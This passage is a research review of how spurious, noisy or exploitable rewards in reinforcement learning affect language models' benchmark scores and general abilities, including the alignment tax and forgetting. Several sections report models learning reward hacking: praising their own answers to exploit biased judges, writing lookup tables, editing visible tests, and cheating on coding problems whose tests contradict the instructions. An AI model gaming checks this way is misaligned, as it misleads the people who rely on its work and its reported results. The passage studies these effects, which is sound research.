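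Results on newer tests fit this explanation. Random rewards raised the model's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Shao and colleagues found that the gains from imperfect rewards largely vanished on the 2025 problems, which were written after the model's training data ended. But each year's test has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little.

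Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic expressions that it could not have memorized. The answers were long decimals that the model rarely matched exactly, so the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. With this reward, the model steadily improved until its average reward exceeded the best it had initially achieved in 16 attempts. Random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and a reward that favoured worse answers quickly ruined performance.

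Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination rather than mathematical strength caused the gains on MATH-500. But besides being new, the task they compared it with was one on which the model was less confident. On ten-step expressions, the model typically gave its tokens a probability of only about 0.5, so it had no strong preference for clipping to reinforce. The experiment shows that random rewards fail when the model isn't already inclined towards the right answer, but not whether that inclination on MATH-500 came from memory or skill.

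The contamination and clipping explanations are also compatible, since clipping could bring out memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the model layers involved in such a switch to memorized answers. However, it counts questions as leaked if the model got them right only after training, so it assumes part of what a test of contamination would have to establish.

### Doubts about clipping

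In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that clipping is too rare to explain the gains. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that, on average, the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, which conflicts with Shao and colleagues' results.

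The difference in size does not rule out the clipping explanation. With random rewards, the ordinary part of the update changes direction at random and averages out to zero, so a much smaller push in a constant direction could still add up over hundreds of steps. The conflicting training runs are a more serious problem. The two teams used similar settings but different prompts, and training without clipping is erratic. In one of Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs, a Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then deteriorated sharply around step 150.

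Chen and colleagues also measured *entropy*, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more answers. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in both cases, so greater confidence in existing answers is not enough to explain the gains.

Their own explanation is that stronger models lose less when rewards are random. Suppose a model gets n of G answers right. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a correct checker would give the right answers a total advantage of

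n(G − n)/G

Chen and colleagues show that random rewards lose, on average, an amount of learning signal equal to the number of right answers times the number of wrong ones, divided by the total. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if eight are right and 1.75 if fourteen are, so a model that is usually right loses less. But this loss is the entire learning signal, whatever the model's accuracy, so random rewards push correct answers neither up nor down on average. The formula helps explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but not why it rises.

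Their experiments give the idea some support. The Llama model, which had learned from the outputs of a stronger model, also gained from random rewards when clipping was on, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed no similar gain. This suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce the gain, since the small Qwen model may also have seen the test. The results don't rule out contamination as a factor, because Chen and colleagues report that both the original Llama model and its teacher showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

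### Random rewards as a probe

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated their own arithmetic word problems to reduce the risk of contamination. They took checkpoints (saved versions) of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model from different points in its original training and trained each for 500 steps of reinforcement learning with either correct or random rewards.

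A checkpoint from early in pretraining gained less than 1 point with either correct or random rewards. By the end of pretraining, the model still solved only 2.5% of problems before training with rewards, but correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, compared with 4.3 for random rewards. Shortly after the start of mid-training, which follows pretraining and uses more carefully chosen text, the model solved 13.5% of problems before training with rewards, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Mao and colleagues call these three stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic, or self-taught.

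The third stage was unstable, with half of the eight runs producing most of the 26.8-point gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from an 11.8-point loss to that 26.8-point gain, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points.

Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on identical sets of answers with identical random rewards. This let them separate the effect of the model from the effect of the answers. On answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On answers written by the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively. Because the later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and rewards, the number of wrong answers that happened to be rewarded cannot fully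 explain the gains.

In another test, the researchers replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the final number on a marked line. A mid-training checkpoint's accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training contained no valid maths problem and no information about correct answers, so the successful runs must have drawn on abilities the model already had.

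Mao and colleagues define *reachability* as the highest average score that any permitted training method can get from a model within a fixed budget. Random-reward training is one such method, so its average score is a lower bound on reachability. They also prove that independent random rewards contain no information about correctness, because training would proceed the same way under any definition of a correct answer. The proof doesn't cover their best-run figures, because picking the best run requires knowing which answers are right.

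Models with the same score can reach very different scores after further training. Two checkpoints that each solved 3.5% of problems reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the gains from random rewards may be shallow, and that the model may only have learned to produce its correct answers more reliably.

### Which gains to credit to the reward

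In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of these gains unresolved. They recommend that researchers include runs with random and format rewards and test on problems newer than the model.

A model trained with correct rewards scored 29.1 points higher on MATH-500 than the starting model, but only 7.7 points higher than a model trained with random rewards. This suggests that most of the gain didn't depend on knowing which answers were correct, though the estimate is rough because the gain from training on any reward and the gain from correct rewards may not simply add up.

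The problem may affect much of the evidence on faulty checkers. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. In one of the 44, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved greatly on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues found that this model could complete 21.2% of the shortened MATH-500 problems exactly, so its final score may overstate how much it learned.

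A higher score after training can also hide damage. If training brings out 20 points' worth of unused ability and destroys 5 points' worth, the score still rises by 15. An evaluator could expose that loss by finding a prompt that gets the best performance from the starting model, then comparing the starting and trained models on new problems. But that comparison would cover only the trained task, and these random-reward experiments did not test whether unrelated abilities had declined.

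## General abilities before and after preference training

Experiments with flawed reward models and verifiers have mostly measured task competence. Researchers measure general competence by testing a model on the same unrelated benchmarks before and after training. They have often done this for training on human preferences, where they call any loss the alignment tax. The first figures, from 2021 and 2022, describe models that are now obsolete, but later studies use the same comparison.

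### The first measurements

Ouyang and colleagues compared the original GPT-3 with one version trained to imitate contractors' answers and two versions trained with reinforcement learning. These scores are for the largest size, 175 billion parameters, with a few solved examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning plus pretraining text |
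|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows (RTE) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

After reinforcement learning, the model scored lower than GPT-3 on four of these five tests and higher on the other. Some of the loss probably came from the earlier imitation training, which had already lowered the translation score by about 5 of the 13 points lost. The 5-point figure is approximate because OpenAI started reinforcement learning from a different imitation model, trained with some pretraining text mixed in.

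The last column shows the results when OpenAI also trained the model during reinforcement learning to predict passages from its pretraining data. This doubled the training time but reversed most of the losses, and contractors liked the answers about as much as before.

A stronger KL penalty worked less well than mixing in pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to 100 times its usual strength on their smallest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. The reward fell sharply, yet the two reading scores never fully recovered. This may be because the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, while pretraining text covers many other subjects.

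### Whether larger models lose less

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that modest interventions did not reduce the performance of large models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) then tested full preference training on models of several sizes, using average accuracy on seven benchmarks that covered subjects such as general knowledge, science and common sense. Small models got much worse. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no solved examples and stayed about the same when it did.

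This pattern suggests that the larger models mainly got better at using abilities they already had. Solved examples show a model what kind of answer the test requires, and preference training may teach it to infer this from the question alone. Bai and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why preference training made models already trained on code better at programming.

They also suggest that larger models are less prone to *catastrophic forgetting*, which means losing old abilities while training on something new. The InstructGPT figures don't follow that pattern. Without the added pretraining text, the reading comprehension score fell by 10.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10.0 at 6 billion and 17.8 at 175 billion. The two teams used different benchmarks, and Bai and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, so model size is only one of several possible reasons for the disagreement.

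### Averaging the old and new weights

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*) tracked the loss of general abilities during training. Their main model was OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter open model already trained to follow instructions. In each of ten rounds, they had the model write 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, scored the answers with a reward model, and trained the model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

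As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Common-sense reasoning improved at first and then fell. Lin and colleagues describe the overall loss as substantial, but it did not visibly limit the rise in reward.

They tried many ways to reduce the loss, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights and restricting training to a small set of added parameters. All of them preserved more of the old abilities, but at the cost of some reward. The best trade-off came from *weight averaging*, which needs no further training of the model:

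θ_average = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

Here θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after preference training, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If a weight goes from 0.50 to 0.70 during training, an α of 0.5 gives 0.60. Across different values of α, averaging kept more of the old abilities at a given reward than nearly all the other methods. It also did better than a KL penalty.

OpenAI's remedy of mixing in pretraining text did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on translation and common sense, even with four times as much pretraining text as preference data. Lin and colleagues suggest that this sample, a tiny fraction of the pretraining data, contained too little of the material that some abilities depend on.

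Their explanation for the success of averaging starts from a simple classifier that relies on several features of its input, each of which sometimes fails. Suppose the old and new models each use n features and have n₀ of them in common. If their tasks are similar, the averaged model is as accurate as a single model with this many features:

2n² / (n + n₀)

With eight features each, that is 16 if the models share none, about 10.7 if they share four, and 8 if they share all eight. Averaging therefore helps most when the two models have learned different ways to do similar things.

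Lin and colleagues argue that language tasks are most alike in a network's early layers, which handle basics such as word meanings. In line with this, averaging only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. This experiment is better evidence than the formula, which describes a much simpler model. But the recovery does not show that the trained model still had its old abilities, because averaging restores part of the old weights.

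### A formula for forgetting

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, express the before-and-after comparison as a formula. They define a model's general capability C as its average score on K benchmarks, and forgetting F as the fall in that average:

C = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K) / K

F = C(before training) − C(after training)

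A positive F means the model got worse. Kim and colleagues trained two open models with DPO on comparisons of more and less helpful answers, and tested them on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, instruction following, science questions, programming and grade-school maths. They measured the benefit of training as how much more often a model gave the preferred answer in a new pair the higher probability.

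| Training data | Forgetting, Llama-3.1-8B | Preference gain, Llama-3.1-8B | Forgetting, Qwen2.5-7B | Preference gain, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 43,835 comparisons | 5.35 | 3.76 | 2.31 | 3.33 |
| A random 5% | 2.09 | 3.16 | 1.13 | 1.92 |
| A selected 5% | 0.86 | 4.61 | 0.38 | 3.39 |

The average combines abilities that changed by very different amounts. After training on all the comparisons, the Llama model lost 9.9 points on instruction following and 8.6 on maths, but only 2.1 on science questions.

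Some of the forgetting came from the amount of training. Training on the full dataset took about 1,000 updates, while training on a random 5% took about 50 and caused less than half as much forgetting. The choice of data also mattered, since the selected 5% caused less forgetting than the random 5% and brought a larger preference gain. Kim and colleagues tuned their selection method on held-out questions from the same five benchmarks, which may have slightly improved its results.

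The method favours pairs of answers that have similar lengths and about the same likelihood per token under the starting model. To test these features, Kim and colleagues divided their comparisons into fifths and trained a separate Llama model on each. Forgetting was 0.08 points for the fifth with the lowest likelihood-based risk score and 3.48 points for the fifth with the highest. Pairs in which the model already favoured the preferred answer were riskier than pairs in which it favoured the other one. Wrong labels therefore probably don't explain most of this forgetting, because the model's ranking matched the human label on the riskier pairs.

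The results for length are closer to a test of a flawed reward. When two answers differ greatly in length, a model can fit the preference by learning to write longer or shorter answers instead of better ones. Forgetting was 0.38 in the fifth of answer pairs with the smallest length differences and 2.19 in the fifth with the largest. But Kim and colleagues point out that large length differences produce larger updates. The extra forgetting could come from the size of the updates, regardless of what the model learned.

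### Safety training of reasoning models

Newer studies make the same comparison in models that write out long chains of reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests, using 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal places a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning written by another model.

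| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

After training on DirectRefusal, the model was worse at reasoning than it had been before it learned to reason at length. Part of this decline may come from a habit of thinking too briefly, which all 1,000 training examples demonstrate. Making the model think for longer, or briefly retraining it on reasoning, would show how much of its reasoning ability remained.

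Length is probably not the whole explanation. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. Huang and colleagues suggest that examples may do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing. SafeChain came from a DeepSeek model, and it lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, by only 1 point for a related DeepSeek model but by 7 points for s1.1-32B.

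A third model, LIMO32B, became worse at reasoning without becoming safer. After SafeChain training, it lost 8 points on GPQA, while its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a sacrifice that training on safety data "will inevitably" cause. That claim is too strong, given the gains that Bai and colleagues measured in large models.

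Huang and colleagues trained their models on example texts, without a reward. Their results show how much damage a small, narrow dataset can do, but reinforcement learning might do less damage.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two kinds of training directly. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or the use of software tools. Some copies learned from correct example answers, and others learned through GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and no KL penalty. They then tested all the copies on six unrelated benchmarks.

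They trained dozens of copies with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on the old benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning, but models trained on example answers lost old abilities as they improved at the new task, most severely in maths. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when they learned science from examples, which is further evidence that larger models don't always forget less.

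The proposed reason is that reinforcement learning moves the model a shorter distance from its starting point. In a simplified version of one of the experiments, a network is given a picture of an even digit, and any even label counts as correct. Suppose the network starts by giving each of the ten labels a probability of 0.1. Reinforcement learning can reach a perfect score by raising all five even labels to 0.2, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the network instead learns from examples that label every even digit "0", it has to put all its probability on that label, and the divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats.

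Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward finds the policy closest to the starting model among those that always pass. One condition is a mathematical property that neural networks generally lack, so in real training this result is a tendency rather than a guarantee.

In the digit experiment, the researchers measured forgetting by how well the network could still classify pictures of clothing. The KL divergence on the digit task predicted 96% of the variation in forgetting, for both kinds of training. Changes in the network's weights predicted at most 58%. The best predictor was the divergence D(Q‖P), where Q is the starting model and P is the trained one. It reverses the usual D(P‖Q) and grows when the trained model stops giving answers that the starting model often gave.

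They also worked out which correct labels would change the network least and trained it on those. It then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that, at least in this small network, forgetting depends more on the answers a model learns to give than on the training algorithm.

### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Divergence predicts forgetting less well in language models. In Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model experiments, it predicted 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO caused less forgetting than training on examples. However, the correlation between divergence and forgetting across models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation.

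*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports mixed results on the link between divergence and forgetting in models that were learning new facts. More divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting on a set of biomedical questions. Each correlation rests on only six training runs, so the evidence is weak either way.

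The theory also fits some kinds of reward better than others. Unlike a pass-or-fail reward, a reward model's score has no natural stopping point, because a slightly higher score is usually possible. Lin and colleagues' model lost many abilities even though it trained on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. In each of the ten rounds, choosing the best of 32 answers let the model diverge by up to about 2.5 nats from the previous round's model, and these divergences could add up.

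Under this theory, a flawed reward could cause less forgetting than a correct one, because it requires a smaller change to the model. Suppose a coding model initially writes correct programs 20% of the time and lookup tables 5% of the time. With a correct verifier, the nearest policy that always passes has a divergence D(P‖Q) of −log 0.20, or 1.61 nats. If the verifier also accepts lookup tables, the divergence falls to −log 0.25, or 1.39 nats.

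But training does not always find the nearest policy. If the model ends up writing only lookup tables, the divergence is −log 0.05, or 3.00 nats. The collapses in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, where one exploit replaced nearly all legitimate work, look more like this case. If distance determines forgetting, a flawed reward's effect on general competence depends on which exploits the model learns and how completely it adopts them.

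### Separating error from distance and narrow data

The rewards in these studies were imperfect but roughly right. For example, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. None of the studies compares a flawed reward with a corrected one, so the drop in general abilities could come from how far training moved the model from its starting point, from the narrow range of the training data, or from errors in the reward.

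The difference between the scores before and after training cannot show how much each of these causes contributed. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to train reasoning models for safety using verifiable rewards, defines the safety tax as this difference and attributes the whole fall in reasoning to safety training. That is reasonable for deciding whether the training was worth the loss in reasoning, but not for finding what caused the loss.

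The control that would isolate the reward's errors is a clean baseline. It starts from the same score as the flawed run, so that score cancels out when the two amounts of forgetting are subtracted:

F(flawed) − F(clean) = C(clean) − C(flawed)

Any shared loss from narrow data also cancels out, so a positive result would mean that errors in the reward made the model worse at other tasks.

Comparing the two runs at equal KL divergence as well would help explain how reward errors reduce general competence. Suppose a model starts at 70% on general benchmarks. After 1,000 updates, the clean run scores 66% at a divergence of 3 nats, and the flawed run scores 62% at 5 nats. The reward errors have lowered the score by 4 points. If the flawed run also scored 66% at 3 nats, the extra loss came as the model diverged further. If it had already fallen to 63% at 3 nats, the further divergence would not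 explain most of the extra loss, and the cause would more likely be something about the exploits themselves. Because divergence predicts forgetting only loosely in language models, researchers would need to repeat both runs several times before trusting a difference of a few points.

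## General abilities after training that rewarded cheating

Few researchers have trained models on a flawed reward and on a corrected version of it, then tested both outside the trained task. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made the fullest comparison in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They built CHERRL, a training environment that lets a researcher add one known flaw to a judge and leave everything else unchanged.

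### A judge with a known bias

The trained model was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. A 27-billion-parameter judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge of the same kind checked the answer for one particular feature. Any answer with that feature earned a bonus:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b, where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise

Depending on the run, the feature was a family of words, a three-part layout, a warm closing phrase, or self-praise such as a final claim that the answer meets every requirement. The clean baseline used only the rubric score.

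The bonus can make training favour worse answers. Suppose the model writes four answers to a medical question. Two contain self-praise and have rubric scores of 0.5, but the bonus raises their reward to 1.0. The other two have rubric scores of 0.7 and get no bonus, so their reward is 0.7. Under GRPO, the self-praising answers get an advantage of +1 and the better ones get −1.

Once every answer in a group contains self-praise, however, the bonus is the same for all of them and cancels out of the advantages. Only the rubric score then separates the answers, so training can resume improving them. The checker that accepted any answer containing "python" provided no such signal, because every answer with the word earned the full reward. A flaw like CHERRL's should therefore harm performance on the trained task less, unless the rewarded feature itself makes answers worse.

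Wang and colleagues trained the model on VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions with detailed requirements, and on the medical conversations of HealthBench. They paired each dataset with four biases, and the model learned to exploit the judge in six of the eight combinations. It never exploited the closing phrases on VerInstruct or the layout on HealthBench, probably because it rarely produced those features there.

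They then gave the models three kinds of test. One was close to the trained task, either HealthBench itself or IFBench, which measures how precisely a model follows instructions. The other two were more general. Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare answers to difficult user requests, and WritingBench covers many kinds of writing.

These are the scores after training on VerInstruct:

| Model | IFBench | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
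|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Clean judge | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Judge favouring certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Judge favouring self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Judge favouring a layout | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

And these are the scores after training on HealthBench:

| Model | HealthBench | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
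| Clean judge | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Judge favouring certain words | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Judge favouring self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| Judge favouring closing phrases | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |

On tasks close to the one they were trained on, all six hacking models did worse than their clean baselines. Two of the medical models still beat the starting model, by 1.6 and 0.4 points. The self-praising medical model scored 6.7 points below the starting model and 11.3 below its clean baseline.

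The IFBench losses may partly reflect the way the test counts errors. Wang and colleagues report its strict score, whereas *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) uses a looser one that forgives small deviations such as an added first or last line. A model that follows an instruction correctly and then adds praise for its own answer could fail the strict test and pass the loose one. The scores are also imprecise. They are consistent with a test of 300 prompts, which would give each score a standard error of about 2.6 points. The clean judge's gain of 1.6 points could therefore easily be due to chance, though the 9.6-point gap between the clean and self-praising models probably isn't.

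### Writing got worse, but Arena-Hard is ambiguous

The clearest sign of a broader loss of ability is on WritingBench, where all six hacking models scored below their clean baselines. Two of the gaps were only 0.1, and the other four ranged from 0.4 to 0.8. The largest gap was a fifth of the baseline's score. The clean models also scored slightly below the starting model, which is the ordinary alignment tax.

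Arena-Hard shows no such pattern, since three of the hacking models beat their clean baselines and three did worse. After training on VerInstruct, the self-praising model scored 2 points above the clean one and slightly above the starting model. Taken at face value, this last result would mean that learning to cheat protected the model's general abilities.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluating model shares some of the biased judge's preferences. Gupta and Joshi describe a precedent in which models trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the gold judge. Those models won 89.6% of comparisons in the creative-writing part of a later version of Arena-Hard, so a high score on that test can result from reward hacking.

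A shared bias doesn't explain all the results. If the evaluator gave higher scores for self-praise in general, the self-praising medical model should have gained too, but it scored 2.1 points below its clean baseline. Either the two models praised themselves in different ways, or the medical model lost so much quality that the evaluator's bias could not make up for it. Some of these differences may also be noise, since the scores have no error bars.

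The same doubt applies in reverse to WritingBench, where the lower scores might reflect a habit that spread beyond the trained task rather than a lost ability. A story that ends with a note about its own excellence is worse for the user, even if the model can write as well as before. To distinguish these explanations, one could tell the hacking models to leave out the rewarded feature, or delete it from their answers, and score them again, but Wang and colleagues did not report such a test.

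### The most harmful bias was the slowest to appear

The models took between 68 and 478 training steps to start exploiting the judge. The models that exploited it by praising themselves started last on both datasets, at steps 478 and 460, yet those two had the lowest scores on tasks similar to the trained one. So how long a model had to cheat doesn't explain how much ability it lost.

A better clue comes from the answers that the model gave in its first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as successful if its rubric score was above 0.5, and calculated an *odds ratio*:

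odds ratio = (odds of the feature among successful answers) / (odds of the feature among unsuccessful answers)

A value below 1 means that the feature tended to occur with failure. They used this ratio to explain when hacking began, because a feature that accompanies good answers becomes more common as those answers do. The ratio also roughly correlates with the final damage.

| Training data and bias | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Gap to clean baseline near the trained task |
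|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 9.6 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 0.86 | 301 | 6.0 |
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | 116 | 6.0 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 11.3 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | 91 | 3.0 |
| HealthBench, closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 4.2 |

On each dataset, the feature with the lowest odds ratio did the most harm. This resembles Egashira and colleagues' finding that a phrase found mostly in bad answers can ruin a model's arithmetic, while one found mostly in good answers only stops it from improving. When the bonus makes a feature of the first kind more common, a worse kind of answer becomes more common too. Self-praise also did the most damage on WritingBench after the medical training, but after VerInstruct it tied with the word bias. With three models per dataset, the pattern could be a coincidence.

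### A large loss from a noisy maths checker

The biggest reported fall in general competence comes from a reward that was mostly noisy rather than easy to cheat. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained maths models with GRPO and checkers that produced false positives and false negatives at different rates. For example, a rule-based checker might reject 12/36 because its answer key lists 1/3.

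Gupta and Joshi report that training on the uncorrected rewards reduced general ability as well as maths performance. For example, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9. Random guessing would get about 25 on four-option questions, so the model lost about three fifths of its advantage over guessing.

In some of these experiments the errors were random, and in others the checker rejected correct answers written in certain formats. Gupta and Joshi do not say which kind of error the ARC-Challenge result comes from, or whether 73.9 was the score before training or after training with a correct checker. If it was the score before training, narrow maths training could have caused some of the 30-point fall. They give no ARC-Challenge scores for other models, so the fall may be specific to this model.

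Cai and colleagues' remedy for the noise provides some evidence about the cause. If a checker accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of correct ones, they can replace each reward r with

corrected reward = (r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

One language-model checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500. Correcting for these error rates changes its reward of 1 to 1.32 and its reward of 0 to −0.67. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 1 (0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67), and wrong answers receive an average of 0. Individual rewards are still wrong, but the errors cancel on average. The correction has to come after GRPO compares the answers within a group, because that comparison would otherwise remove it.

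A second version of the correction needs only the rate of false rejections. When the checker's errors depended on format, it raised the maths score from 20.4 to 31.2. Gupta and Joshi attribute the loss of general ability to uncorrected noise, so the corrected models presumably kept more of that ability. Since both sets of models trained on the same kind of maths problems, the checker's errors would then be at least partly responsible for the loss.

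A model cannot exploit purely random reward errors, so any damage they do must have another cause. One possibility is that GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, which keeps the updates large even when much of the difference between answers is noise. The model then changes just as much while learning less maths, and some of those changes may disturb unrelated abilities. Rad and colleagues' theory covers only the trained task, so it would not predict damage to other abilities. A more mundane explanation is that the model learned to write maths answers in a format that a multiple-choice test scores as wrong. Briefly retraining it on a few science questions would help show whether it kept its knowledge.

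*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) reports a much smaller effect in the same direction. It studies maths training in which some of the answer keys are wrong. A wrong key matters most when the model can produce that wrong answer. If the key is 17 and the model never answers 17, all its answers are marked wrong and GRPO learns nothing from them. Repairing doubtful keys during training improved the average score on ARC-Challenge, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by 3.3 to 4.6 points.

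That improvement could mean that wrong keys degrade general abilities, or that better maths training helps a model reason about science and the noisy runs missed that gain. Either way, the flawed run would score below the corrected one, so only a comparison with the starting model's scores can distinguish the two explanations.

### Coding tasks that a model could cheat on

Khursheed and colleagues studied a larger model and more elaborate exploits. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, and two versions of it that they had first taught to follow a written constitution. They used coding tasks that the model could pass by cheating. In some tasks, the model could see and even edit the test cases. In others, it had to rebuild part of a software library while the original, which it was not allowed to use, was still installed on the machine.

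Training lasted 50 steps, each with 40 tasks and eight attempts per task, for 16,000 attempts in total. To measure cheating, the researchers used coding problems altered so that the tests contradict the instructions, which means a program that follows the instructions cannot pass. On altered problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, gpt-oss-20b's pass rate rose from 3% to 38%.

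Khursheed and colleagues also tried the models on the original problems, where the tests are sound. Solve rates rose on LiveCodeBench but fell on SWE-bench, which consists of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Outside coding, accuracy on GPQA fell slightly. They conclude that this training "costs little capability", which is fair for GPQA but less so for SWE-bench.

The models may have improved on LiveCodeBench because they became better programmers after practising on thousands of coding attempts. But if they could see the tests, some of the extra solutions might have been little more than lookup tables, which only hidden tests would detect.

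Some of the gain might also come from the models finishing more of their answers. Khursheed and colleagues tested the two constitution-trained models on altered LiveCodeBench problems without tools. Before the coding training, 81% to 82% of the answers were complete enough to use, compared with at least 91% afterwards. Finishing more answers would help users, but it isn't much evidence of better programming.

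Coding scores also depended on what else the training contained. In some runs, the researchers added questions that rewarded the model for following its constitution, which accounted for about a quarter of the text it generated. This raised one model's solve rate on LiveCodeBench from 66% to 82% and the other's on SWE-bench from 49% to 57%. Adding ordinary chat didn't produce a similar rise. The loss on SWE-bench was therefore not an inevitable result of learning to cheat, although it isn't obvious why questions about a constitution would help with debugging.

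The study has no clean baseline for these scores. Khursheed and colleagues trained the two constitution-following models on bug-fixing tasks with protected tests, but the comparison of solve rates omits those runs, and the tasks differed from the hackable ones. Honest training might have raised LiveCodeBench scores further, or lowered SWE-bench scores just as much.

They also excluded one run from every evaluation because the model had partly broken down. Its reasoning was missing on most turns, and only 11% of its answers on one test were usable. Excluding the run is sensible in a study of how models cheat, but in a study of lost competence it makes the average loss look smaller by omitting part of the result. Still, unstable training rather than the reward could have caused a single breakdown.

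### What might explain the different results

The results of these experiments range from a 30-point fall on a science test to almost no change on another. The experiments differ in so many ways that no single factor can account for the spread, but some explanations fit better than others.

How easily a model can cheat does not seem to determine how much its general abilities decline. The largest fall came with noisy checkers, while gpt-oss-20b learned to cheat on a third of impossible problems and its GPQA score barely changed. A reward can evidently damage general abilities without teaching a model to exploit it, and it also seems possible for a model to learn to exploit a reward without that damage.

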